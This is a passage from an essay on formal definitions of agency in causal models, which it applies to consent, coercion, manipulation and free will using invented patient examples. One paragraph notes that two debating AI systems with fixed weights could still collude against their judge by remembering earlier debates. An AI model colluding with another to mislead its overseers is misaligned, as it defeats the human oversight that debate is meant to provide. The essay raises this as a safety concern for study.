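Jørgensen and colleagues start from rationality relations, which list the decision rules that a player might adopt. Hammond and colleagues used these lists to predict what known players would do, while Jørgensen and colleagues use them to check whether something is a player. In their models, a function already determines how each mechanism responds to the others. A variable is an agent, for a given utility function and type of rationality, if its rule is on the list in every setting. They mostly use best responses, so the list usually contains the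 rules with the highest expected utility.

They also make utility a function of ordinary variables instead of giving it a node of its own. For example, one agent might want more bicycles in the world and another fewer. If each had a utility node, the two nodes would be logically related, since both depend on the number of bicycles, although neither would cause the other.

They call an agent non-trivial if, given the same observations, it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The mouse is a non-trivial agent and the ordinary wind-up toy is not.

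This is a weaker requirement than a terminal edge. The toy on the bending floor always sets off towards the side where the cheese usually lies. This rule is a best response for the goal of setting off towards the cheese, and it changes when the cheese's usual side changes, so the toy is a non-trivial agent. The 2022 test excludes the toy because its rule still responds to that change when the toy's direction has no effects.

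A mechanised abstraction connects a detailed model to a simpler one. It has three parts:

1. An alignment assigns each simple variable a group of detailed variables. The groups cannot overlap, and some detailed variables may belong to none.
2. Value maps, τ, compute the value of each simple variable from its group.
3. Intervention maps, ω, translate settings of a group's mechanisms into a setting of the simple variable's mechanism. They need not translate every setting.

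Write V for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω translates, and also with no intervention,

P(τ(V) | do(y)) = P(V* | do(ω(y))).

In other words, we get the same predictions whether we intervene and then simplify or simplify and then intervene. If the mechanisms have several equilibria, the models must agree on the whole set of resulting distributions. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms is the translation of some setting of the detailed model's mechanisms.

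Neither paper applies this definition to the thermometer, but it fits well. Let T* stand for the blueprint and the thermometer together and take the thermometer's value, and let ω combine the designer's rule with the workshop's convention. If the official scale changes to Fahrenheit, the detailed model predicts blueprint 2 and a Fahrenheit thermometer, and the simple model, which omits the blueprint, also predicts a Fahrenheit thermometer. Their predictions match under other interventions too. The simple model is therefore a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and the two labels are compatible.

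### When several agents make one

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an actor and a critic together form one agent. Their proof uses a version of this system with two actions, two states and a reward of 0 or 1. Their simple model keeps the action, the state and the reward, but drops the critic's list of predictions and the utilities of the actor and the critic.

Suppose, for example, that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, and that the reward comes with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. The critic's list is

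(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) = (0.24, 0.73),

so the actor takes action 1. A single agent that maximised reward would compare the same two numbers and make the same choice. This works for any probabilities, so the simple model is a strong mechanised abstraction, and its one decision-maker is a best-responding agent with the reward as its utility. As before, this requires a critic that rates even untried actions correctly.

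Two agents that share a goal cannot always be treated as one. In another example, two players each choose 0 or 1. They share a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. Two best-responding players could also settle on 0 and 0, since neither gains by changing alone. The detailed model then has two equilibria and the simple model has only one, so the abstraction fails. The 2022 algorithm would group these players into one agent, because both respond to the same utility.

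The abstraction succeeds if each player chooses assuming that the other will then respond in the best way. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first-mover rationality, and the landlord with the eviction policy reasons similarly. So whether the two players are one agent can depend on how they reason, even if their goals stay the same.

For a larger test, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where Q is the total pollution of all five countries and the coefficients differ between citizens. The researchers lowered citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium. They tried to predict this equilibrium with a model of only five agents, in which each country has the utility Aq − Bq² − DQ². They trained a neural network on 1,000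 interventions to translate the changes in a into a value of A/B for each country.

They compared three voting systems. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level that maximises the sum of their utilities. Under median voting, it adopts the median vote. Under random dictatorship, one citizen drawn at random decides. On 500 new interventions, the average errors, summed over countries, were:

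| Voting system | Error from predicting no change | Error of the five-agent model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

For VCG, the abstraction is exact because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the remaining error comes from fitting the model. Jørgensen and colleagues take the low error for median voting as a sign that the collective-agent model works well there too.

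This is weak evidence of agency, however. The five-agent model can return any pollution level q if we set a country's A/B to 2(q + (D/B)Q). The network's input includes every citizen's change, so in principle it could match any deterministic voting system, even one that pursued no sensible goal. Random dictatorship is hard to predict at least partly because nobody knows who will win the draw. A more demanding test would make each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens.

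### How a fixed rule becomes an adaptive one

In these examples, the detailed model already contains agents. Kenton and colleagues' bandit example shows how an arrow between mechanisms can arise from a learning process whose instructions never change. They leave the learning rule open, so suppose that the bandit algorithm has two options, or arms, A and B, which pay 1 with probabilities a and b and otherwise pay nothing. The algorithm picks at random in round 1. In round 2 it picks the same arm again if it paid, and otherwise switches. The derivation has three steps:

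1. Draw both rounds, with choices X₁ and X₂ and rewards U₁ and U₂. The rule for the second choice, X̃₂, depends on X₁ and U₁, which are events.
2. Sum out X₁ and U₁. The algorithm picks A in round 2 if it tried A and won, or tried B and lost, so P(A) = ½a + ½(1 − b). This depends on a and b, so there is now an arrow from the reward mechanism Ũ₁ to X̃₂.
3. Merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. An intervention on the merged mechanism Ũ changes the rewards in both rounds, while an observation of the merged rule X̃ is an observation of the rule in round 2. The result is a graph with one choice, one reward and an arrow from Ũ to X̃.

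If a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the bandit algorithm picks A with probability 0.8 in round 2. If we swap the arms' payouts, the probability drops to 0.2. The arrow is also terminal, because when the choice of arm makes no difference to the reward, a equals b and P(A) is ½ however high the rewards are. The 2022 algorithm therefore labels the choice a decision and the reward its utility. The agent it finds is suboptimal, since the best response would be to pick the better arm every time.

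The instruction "stay if it paid, otherwise switch" has been as fixed as the till's pricing formula throughout. Abel and colleagues' two observers, who disagree about whether a fixed policy adapts, could be describing this algorithm before and after step 2.

### Agents in a physical world model

In a world model that has only particles and laws of motion, all mechanisms are independent of one another because physical laws do not adapt. The 2022 test therefore finds no agents in such a model, even in a region that contains a mouse.

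The bandit example suggests a solution. The mouse's decision rule is a physical state of its brain, caused by past events, so in the particle model it is an object-level fact. The usual place of the cheese is also an object-level fact, since moving the cheese changes the positions of particles and not the laws they follow. If we sum out the mouse's earlier trips, the effect of past cheese on its brain becomes an arrow between mechanisms. The particle model therefore contains the mouse as an agent in the sense that it can be abstracted into a simpler model in which the mouse is an agent. The reasoner still has to find that abstraction, and testing the particles one by one would not reveal it.

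*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* proposes a different solution that uses agent-specific laws at a coarse-grained level and causation between levels. The bandit doesn't need extra laws to adapt, because its coarse rule follows arithmetically from the fixed instruction. Whether the bandit is the ultimate source of its actions is a separate question, and one closer to that paper's concern.

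One of Jørgensen and colleagues' results might seem to rule out the solution from the bandit example. Suppose that a simple model is a strong mechanised abstraction of a detailed one, and let S* be one of its variables. Their proposition says that S* is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The value map for the parents of S* is injective, meaning that it never gives two different detailed values the same simple value.
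- The mechanisms in the group for S* are independent, meaning that each keeps the same setting however the other mechanisms change.

Physical laws always meet the independence condition. If a mouse's choice also met the condition on parent variables, the proposition would imply that the mouse is not an agent.

However, the proposition as stated is false. One counterexample, which is not in the paper, is the frozen policy that goes wherever the cheese was last time. Suppose there is no ice and the cheese is either always on the left or always on the right. The detailed model has the cheese's position on the last trip (C₁), its position on this trip (C₂), and the choice (D), which copies C₁. In the simple model, C* stands for both positions and takes the value of C₂, and D* stands for D. Let ω translate only those interventions that put the cheese on the same side both times, and only the rules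 "always left" and "always right" for D.

The simple model is a strong abstraction, in which moving the cheese changes the rule for D*. D* has no parents, so the condition about parents holds trivially. The copying rule never changes, so the condition about independence holds too. Yet D* always makes the best choice for getting the cheese and switches sides when the cheese does, so it is a non-trivial agent.

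The proof wrongly assumes that a fixed mechanism always gives the choice the same distribution once we know the detailed variables behind its parents. That holds only if those variables include every outside cause of the choice, and here C₁ is missing. We can repair the proposition by adding this requirement and excluding anything the choice affects.

The repaired proposition implies that when the laws are fixed and the parents come before the choice, a non-trivial agent can appear only if the simple model omits or merges some of the causes of its choice. If we include the mouse's memory as something it observes, the rule from memory to movement is as fixed as a law, and the agent disappears from the graph. A more detailed world model can therefore remove an agent even though the mouse has not changed.

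The missing condition also matters for AI safety. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this one could help rule out collusion between AI systems that debate each other so a judge can find the truth. Two models with fixed weights may have independent mechanisms, but they could still adapt together to the judge if they remember earlier debates.

### What it means to preserve an agent

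We can now state what a translation between world models would have to do to preserve an agent. A translation consists of a value map τ from the new model's variables to the old ones, and an intervention map ω from the new model's interventions to the old ones. De Blanc's φ also went from new to old. Let R be a set of regimes. The translation preserves an agent with decision D and utility function U over R if it meets four conditions:

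1. τ recovers D, everything the agent observes when it makes that choice, and the variables that U depends on.
2. Every regime in R has a counterpart in the new model, both when the agent responds for itself and when someone fixes its decision rule. The two models give the same probabilities for the recovered variables in each case.
3. The agent's rule is acceptable for U, under its type of rationality, in every regime in R, and at least two of these regimes lead it to follow different rules.
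4. R includes regimes in which D has no effect on the variables in U. Across these regimes, the agent's rule does not respond to changes in how those variables behave.

The conditions on τ and the counterparts mean that the old model, limited to these variables and regimes, is a strong mechanised abstraction of the new one. The conditions on the agent's rule combine non-trivial agency with the idea behind terminal edges, and ensure that R is varied enough to show that the system is an agent. We could define an approximate translation by allowing the probabilities to differ slightly. The definition does not guarantee that a translation exists, though the theorem on natural latents guarantees one for some distinctions.

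A map that swaps the mouse and the toy passes the test of equal probabilities if R contains only the original room, but fails if R also includes the regime with the cheese on the left, because the toy would not turn round.

The new model doesn't have to label D as a decision. The particle model could preserve the mouse without any such labels. But the new model must do more than contain some agent. If a reasoner replaces the full thermometer model with the one that has no blueprint, the 2022 test still finds an agent. But if R includes both of the workshop's conventions, a Celsius thermometer could have come from either blueprint, so τ cannot recover what the designer drew.

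## Persons, choice and consent after a change of world model

A new world model may still contain an agent but leave out what people valued about that agent. If two patients have the same operation and recover equally well, but only one of them really agreed to it, a reasoner that values consent needs its new model to distinguish them.

Nobody seems to have published work applying mechanised causal graphs to consent. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) analyses consent in systems of several software agents but leaves modelling it to later research. The closest formal work is *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which defines an agent's intentions by how its behaviour would adapt. The argument below combines that definition with the 2022 test for discovering agents and older philosophical work on consent and free will. The patients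 and their numbers are invented.

### Two identical signatures

Consent can make an act permissible without changing anything else about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body is generally impermissible without informed and voluntary consent, even if it is meant to help. So two operations with the same results can differ in value if only one of the patients consented.

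Suppose an informed patient signs a consent form because an operation will relieve her pain. She would refuse if she learned that the operation had started to do more harm than good. A second patient follows a script and signs whatever the hospital puts in front of him. As long as the operation helps, the hospital's records of the two patients are identical. An agent values operating on the informed patient at +1, operating on the scripted patient at −1, and not operating at 0.

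A world model fitted only to these records needs only one state for both patients. If the translation gives the informed patient a weight of 0.8 and the scripted one 0.2, the averaging described earlier gives the merged state a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The agent now operates on the scripted patient, although it previously rated this worse than doing nothing.

The agent also loses its reason to check which patients are informed. Suppose that one patient in five follows a script, and that talking to a patient reveals whether they do but lowers the value by 0.1. With the old model, the agent can talk to everyone and operate only on the informed patients. This is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per patient, compared with 0.6 for operating on everyone. With the new model, every operation is worth 0.6 whatever the conversation reveals, so talking would only lose 0.1 and the agent stops asking.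 This may do more damage than the wrong value, because an agent that kept asking could have rediscovered the difference between the two kinds of patient.

Once the operation becomes harmful and both patients hear about it, a model that treats them alike must predict at least one patient's answer wrongly. If the new model also has to cover this regime, it must contain something that distinguishes the patients, even if it has no concept of consent. This is the argument for preserving the arrow from an operation's effects to a patient's rule for answering.

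### Six patients

The arrow could be necessary for consent without being sufficient. To test this, let h be the value of the operation to the patient and c the cost to the patient of refusing. A patient who weighs the two signs if h is greater than −c. Normally h is 5 and c is 0, and the experimenter can change h to −5 for every operation. Besides the informed and the scripted patient, there are four others:

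- The deceived patient relies on the clinic's leaflet, which describes the operation as beneficial whatever it does.
- The coerced patient's family will throw her out if she refuses, so c is 8.
- The manipulated patient has to sign forty harmless forms first, until signing becomes a habit. He would stop only for an operation that looked worse than −8.
- The principled refuser turns down the operation whatever its outcome.

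Their answers are:

| Patient | h = 5 | h = −5, told directly | h = −5, relying on the clinic | h = −5, told directly, threat and extra forms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | yes | no | no | no |
| Scripted | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deceived | yes | no | yes | no |
| Coerced | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Manipulated | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Principled refuser | no | no | no | no |

If the experimenter tells the deceived patient that the operation has become harmful, he refuses, so there is an arrow from the operation's effects to his answer rule, as with the informed patient. If he has to rely on the leaflet, he still signs, so the arrow is missing, as with the scripted patient. Both experiments are needed to identify him as deceived.

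Kenton and colleagues need interventions that the decision-maker can learn about, so they favour telling him directly. That is sensible for finding agents, but it hides deception, because the experimenter corrects the patient's false belief before asking for his answer. A test for consent has to ask the patient without first correcting what he read in the clinic's leaflet.

**Coercion.** The coerced patient still signs when h falls to −5, because losing her home would be worse, but she refuses if h falls to −10. She is adapting to the operation's effects, so her rule has a terminal edge from them, as well as one from the cost of refusing, c. The informed patient's rule has the same two edges. Nobody is threatening her, but she too would sign at −5 if someone did, and the 2022 algorithm draws an arrow if the rule changes in any setting. The two patients therefore have the same mechanised graph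 and differ only in the current value of c.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention distinguishes the coerced patient from the informed one. On their account, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that another action also caused it would make that action at least as good as the one chosen. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were going to grow anyway. Suppose the operation really is worth −5 to the coerced patient, so that signing is worth −5 and refusing, which loses her home, is worth −8. If refusing also let her keep her home, it would be worth 0 and she would refuse, so she signs in order to keep her home. If refusing also brought on the effects of the operation, it would be worth −13, still worse than signing, so she does not intend those effects. The informed patient at h = 5 does intend them, because she would have no reason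 to sign if relief were coming anyway.

Yet a patient with appendicitis can have the same numbers. The operation's pain and risks are a loss of 5 to him, and going without it is a loss of 8. He too signs to avoid the larger loss, but his consent is valid. The cases differ in where the loss from refusing comes from. The family made its threat to get a signature and would have no reason to keep it up if the signature were certain, whereas appendicitis would still be just as dangerous.

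So evidence of coercion has to come partly from the family's decision rule, which the 2022 algorithm would miss. The family wants the operation to happen, but throwing the patient out does not cause the operation. The algorithm would therefore label the punishment a chance event, as with the landlord's evictions, and the threat would look like a natural risk such as a disease. An experimenter would have to guarantee the signature and see whether the threat went away.

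*SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, distinguishes removing a person's options from attaching penalties or offers to them. Coercion that removes options can leave no decision rule to examine. If the consent form has no box for "no", the person can only answer "yes", and changing the operation's effects cannot change that answer.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately bypassing or diminishing the target's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. The forty forms do this through habit. Kenton and colleagues observe that people may be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. The manipulated patient is a mixture of the two, since he would still refuse an operation worth −10.

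The manipulated patient's graph does differ from the coerced patient's. Suppose the experimenter decides at random who has the operation and who loses their home, so that the signature has no effect on either. The threat then gives the coerced patient no reason to sign, but the manipulated patient still signs out of habit. The arrow from the threat to her rule is therefore terminal, while the arrow from the clinic's paperwork to his is not. This distinguishes influence that works through the consequences of signing from influence that bypasses them. A non-terminal arrow is not a reliable sign of manipulation, though, because tiredness or politeness could also produce one.

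Whether the clinic is manipulating him depends on why it uses the forms. If they take staff time, and the clinic would drop them once it was sure of the signature, it is using them to get the signature. If it would keep them because an insurer requires them, the habit is a side effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers covertness as well as incentives, intent and harm. Testing for covertness requires one more experiment, in which someone explains to the patient how the forms are affecting him.

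Intending to get a particular answer doesn't amount to manipulation. An honest doctor and a manipulative clinic may both want a signature. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommender whose goal is to keep its user watching. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, so a policy of matching the user's taste and a policy of showing addictive content both succeed every time. But if the user stopped being tempted by addictive content, only the first policy would still succeed.

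Someone who refuses an operation on principle would follow the same rule even if the operation's effects were different, so the causal graph has no arrow from those effects to her rule. In the graph, she looks the same as someone following a script to say no, although her refusal may be the most considered decision of the six. A reasoner that respected only answers that depend on outcomes would override her refusal.

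Adding variables sometimes helps. A patient who refuses blood for religious reasons may accept a substitute that contains none, so her rule responds to what the treatment contains. But someone who objects to all medical treatment would refuse every version of it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest modelling preferences about one's own preferences with another layer of mechanisms that control the ones below. On that layer, the refuser's rule might depend on her faith, whereas the script does not depend on her beliefs. Few experimenters could change a person's faith, and none should do it to find out whether her refusal counts. For such people the test gives the wrong answer, and a reasoner needs another basis for respecting them, such as their own account of their reasons.

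### The conditions of informed consent

Philosophers have worked out in detail what valid consent requires. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, start from a list common in medicine and law: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. They accept these as elements of hospital practice but reject them as a definition of informed consent, because a physician who needs an operation may understand it without being told anything.

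In their own analysis, a patient gives informed consent by authorising a professional to do something. The patient must do this intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A patient who meets the same conditions but withholds authorisation gives an informed refusal.

The six patients show how far causal experiments can test these conditions. Understanding requires, roughly, that the patient's answer would depend on the operation's effects through the sources she actually has. The physician meets this condition without needing a leaflet, but the deceived patient does not. Absence of control requires that her answer would be the same without other people's threats and tricks. Ward and colleagues' definition covers much of what it means to act intentionally. A reasoner that preserved all these dependences, including those in other people's decision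 rules, would keep much of what Faden and Beauchamp require.

Authorisation is harder to find in a causal graph. Faden and Beauchamp describe a patient, John, who agrees to a treatment plan because he takes it as the doctor's order. He submits without giving permission, much as a child submits to a school principal's punishment. To authorise something, a person has to understand that they are taking on responsibility and giving someone else the right to proceed. John might well have objected if the treatment had been harmful, so the graph could have the same arrow from the treatment's effects to his decision rule as it would for a patient who gives permission.

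Further regimes would reveal part of the difference. If the form also allowed the surgeon to perform any other operation that seemed useful, a patient who knew she was granting permission would probably hesitate, while John would still sign. But the right that a signature transfers is a moral or legal fact, and it affects the surgeon's conduct only if the surgeon respects it.

In another of Faden and Beauchamp's cases, nineteen-year-old Carol donates a kidney to her badly injured twin. She understands the operation and has long thought about what she would do in this situation. But her state sets the age of consent for surgery at twenty-one, and her parents sue the hospital. Faden and Beauchamp say that Carol gave informed consent in the sense that she autonomously authorised the operation, but not in the sense that her consent was effective under the rules. If the legal age were eighteen,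 the same decision, made in the same way, would be informed consent in both senses. A world model that preserved Carol's decision rule but dropped the statute would lose this difference.

They also mention that a patient could autonomously let a physician make all decisions about treatment. If the physician later chooses an operation, the patient gives no answer that could change if the operation's effects were different. The patient consented earlier, by deciding to delegate. In a model that starts after that decision, only the physician seems to choose, much as the thermometer becomes a decision when the modeller leaves out its blueprint.

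A change of world model creates another difficulty, because people consent to things under a description. Ward and colleagues define intention relative to the agent's own beliefs. In an example they take from the literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and hits a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because in his model the pedestrian and his uncle were different people.

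Suppose a patient agrees to take aspirin but refuses acetylsalicylic acid, which she believes is a different drug. A chemist's model represents both treatments as one state because they are the same substance. In that model she has both accepted and refused the same treatment, and a planner might count her acceptance as consent and ignore her refusal. The planner can avoid this mistake only if its model also represents the distinction she draws. Preserving her decision rule therefore means preserving its inputs as she understands them, even when the new model no longer needs the distinction for chemistry.

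### The process behind a choice

A person can make their own choice even when they could not have done anything else. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagined that Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

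In a hospital version, a device in the patient's brain might turn any "no" into a "yes". The informed patient decides to sign for her own reasons, and the device does nothing. If an experimenter makes the operation harmful, she decides to refuse, but the device turns her "no" into a "yes" and she signs. She signs in every regime, so the 2022 test classes her with the scripted patient, although she decided for herself.

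John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza address such cases in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by asking what would happen if the process that actually led to the action operated under different circumstances. They call this process a mechanism, meaning something like ordinary deliberation or hypnosis, not the rule for a variable in a graph. The process has to be "moderately reasons-responsive", which means that the person would recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and, in at least one possible case, would act on a good reason to do otherwise. In the hospital case, the process that led to the signature was the patient's deliberation without the device. With the device switched off, she would refuse the harmful operation.

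Their account resembles the 2022 test but requires more. If a patient refused at h = −5 and signed at h = −10, there would be an arrow from the operation's effects to her rule, but no intelligible pattern of reasons. We could try to repair the test for Frankfurt's case by adding a variable for what the patient decides before the device can act. But the device makes this decision irrelevant to what follows, and the ideal agents of the 2022 theorem don't adapt a choice that has no effects, so the experimenter has to know about the device and disable it first. A new world model would therefore need to record which process produced a choice, as well as how the person's answers vary.

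It isn't obvious that the patient with the device has consented. She seems to meet Faden and Beauchamp's conditions, because nobody actually controlled her. But her refusal would not have stopped the surgeon, and much of the point of asking for consent is that a refusal stops the operation. People who value choice may want their decisions both to be their own and to take effect. The translation conditions in the previous section can protect the second if the model includes what the patient decides before the device acts, because the conditions also cover cases where someone sets her decision rule. If we set it to "always refuse", the operation goes ahead in the hospital with the device but not in an ordinary one.

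A planner might have the same effect as the device without any implant, by arranging things so well that people's decisions stop making a difference. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that AI systems that satisfy people's intentions can still reduce their agency, so preserving agency should be a separate target. A goal defined only by good outcomes, or only by signatures, would give such a planner no reason to preserve people's agency.

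Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the person's own, which depends partly on its history. Derk Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* discusses cases involving a man called Plum. In one case, others manipulate Plum directly just before he acts. In another, they fix everything about him at the start of his life. Fischer holds that Plum is not responsible in the first case, because the process isn't his own, but that he can be responsible in the second.

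If this is right, experiments on how someone would respond now cannot settle whether a choice is theirs. Suppose one patient formed her attitude to risk over forty years and another received the same attitude last night from a brain implant. They would give the same answer in every regime, so a translation could preserve their response patterns and still treat the two patients as the same. The preference for an original painting over its copy raised the same problem, but here the history that the translation loses affects whether a surgeon may operate.

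### Alternatives in a deterministic model

Someone who adopts a deterministic physical model may wonder whether choice still exists in it. If the particles in a patient's brain can move in only one way, it seems she could never have refused.

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argued that this confuses two kinds of possibility. In a deterministic world, each complete physical state has only one future, but many physical states can fit the same description of an agent and her surroundings. Suppose that the description "in pain, well informed, still deciding" fits both brain state b₁, which leads to "yes", and brain state b₂, which leads to "no". Each brain state allows only one answer, but both answers are possible given only the agent's state as described.

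One objection is that the patient is always in one brain state or the other, so only one answer was ever open to her. List's reply in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* includes an indispensability argument for treating free will as a real phenomenon at a higher level than physics. On this view, the coarser kind of possibility is what matters for choice, and it doesn't conflict with physics.

List allowed that a critic could refute him by showing that physical determinism rules out alternatives at the level of the agent. *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter 2019) took up this challenge with a simple probabilistic model, built from assumptions to which List's approach is committed, and concluded that determinism does rule out such alternatives. The disagreement is thus about how the physical level and the agent's level are connected, and a reasoner who adopts a particle model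 would not have to settle it first. The particle model contains both patients' brain states and every fact about what the patient would do if the operation's effects were different.

List's alternatives also differ from what the 2022 test measures. A coin that we describe only as "tossed by hand" can land either way in his sense, although physics settles each toss. The coin makes no choice, so we need something besides alternatives to identify an agent. Conversely, the informed patient, who always signs when h is 5, counts as an agent in the 2022 sense because she would refuse at −5, even if every brain state that fits her present description leads to "yes".

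For consent, how a person would respond to worse terms seems more important than whether she might have refused the terms she was offered. We don't think less of a patient's agreement when the treatment was so clearly good that she was certain to accept it. Consent is therefore fairly robust to a move to deterministic physics, since a deterministic model can represent her response to worse terms as well as an indeterministic one can. Finding her decision rule may still require grouping physical states, but a mechanised abstraction already does this kind of grouping.

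### Who counts as a person

So far, everyone who signed or refused was clearly a person. A reasoner that used the test to find the persons in its new model would count as persons a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit and the training process behind a frozen policy. MacDermott and colleagues note that their use of "agent" excludes a completely paralysed person, who has no way to choose an action. They wanted a term for goal-directed systems that act, but a designer who wrote "protect the agents" into a goal would be using it to decide who matters, which they did not intend.

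The number of agents is no more reliable. Jørgensen and colleagues mention the idea that individual minds are themselves composed of smaller agents. If so, there is no special reason to treat the agents at any one level of description as the real ones. Under one voting system in their pollution example, both the 1,000 citizens and their five countries are agents. Counting both levels gives a population of 1,005, excluding any agents inside the citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency.

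According to a long-standing view, some kind of agency is what gives a being moral standing. Immanuel Kant held that rational beings, who can set their own ends, have a dignity that forbids using them merely as means. This explains well why it is wrong to override someone's decision even for their own good. *SHAPE* reports that many writers hold that human agency has intrinsic moral value, so reducing it may be wrong even when the person ends up better off.

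A defender of this view can say that the paralysed person still has a decision rule and has lost only the means of expressing it. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about Mr Jones. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, but he could still walk around his garden. If a brain-computer interface let the paralysed person speak, their answers would presumably respond to reasons as before. So a reasoner could include regimes with such a device when it looks for persons. This would not help with people who have lost the capacity to decide, or with newborn babies, who have barely developed it. For them, the defender has to appeal to past or future agency, or concede that something else can also ground moral standing.

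The view also does not imply that firms have Kantian dignity. Kantian agency includes governing oneself by principles, which is much more than adapting a price. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) draws a similar distinction. It seeks a definition of agency that machines could meet, and sets aside Kantian self-governance on the grounds that it requires some form of consciousness. Its own definition, which requires neither life nor consciousness, is that an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on its repertoire of possible behaviour and on its surroundings. If this reading of Kant is right, even the view that agency grounds moral standing depends on a fact about consciousness, which the arrows between mechanisms do not show.

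The rival view is that moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity to feel. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. On this view, firms and training processes have no standing of their own unless they feel something, and a paralysed person who is awake has as much standing as anyone.

A person who fails every test of adaptation can plainly still matter, and surgery provides the clearest case. Occasionally a patient regains awareness during an operation while a muscle relaxant keeps them still. The patient then has no behaviour for the surgeon to change, so they fail every such test even though they are aware.

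The sentience view has more trouble explaining why consent matters. If a surgeon secretly operates on a patient who refused, and the operation helps and nobody ever finds out, there may be no suffering to object to. Defenders of the view can reply, correctly, that a practice of secret overrides would cause fear and abuse in the long run, but this makes the wrong done to this patient depend on what happens to other people. It seems more plausible that sentience gives a being an interest in not being hurt, while agency, the ability to weigh reasons, gives it some authority over what happens to its body.

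Keeping decision rules in the new world model would then protect that authority but not the interest in not being hurt. Whether the motionless patient is awake is a separate fact, and a model fitted to patients' movements would use the same state for a motionless patient who is awake and one who is unconscious. A reasoner with such a model could ask every patient for consent before surgery and still fail to notice when one of them woke up during it.
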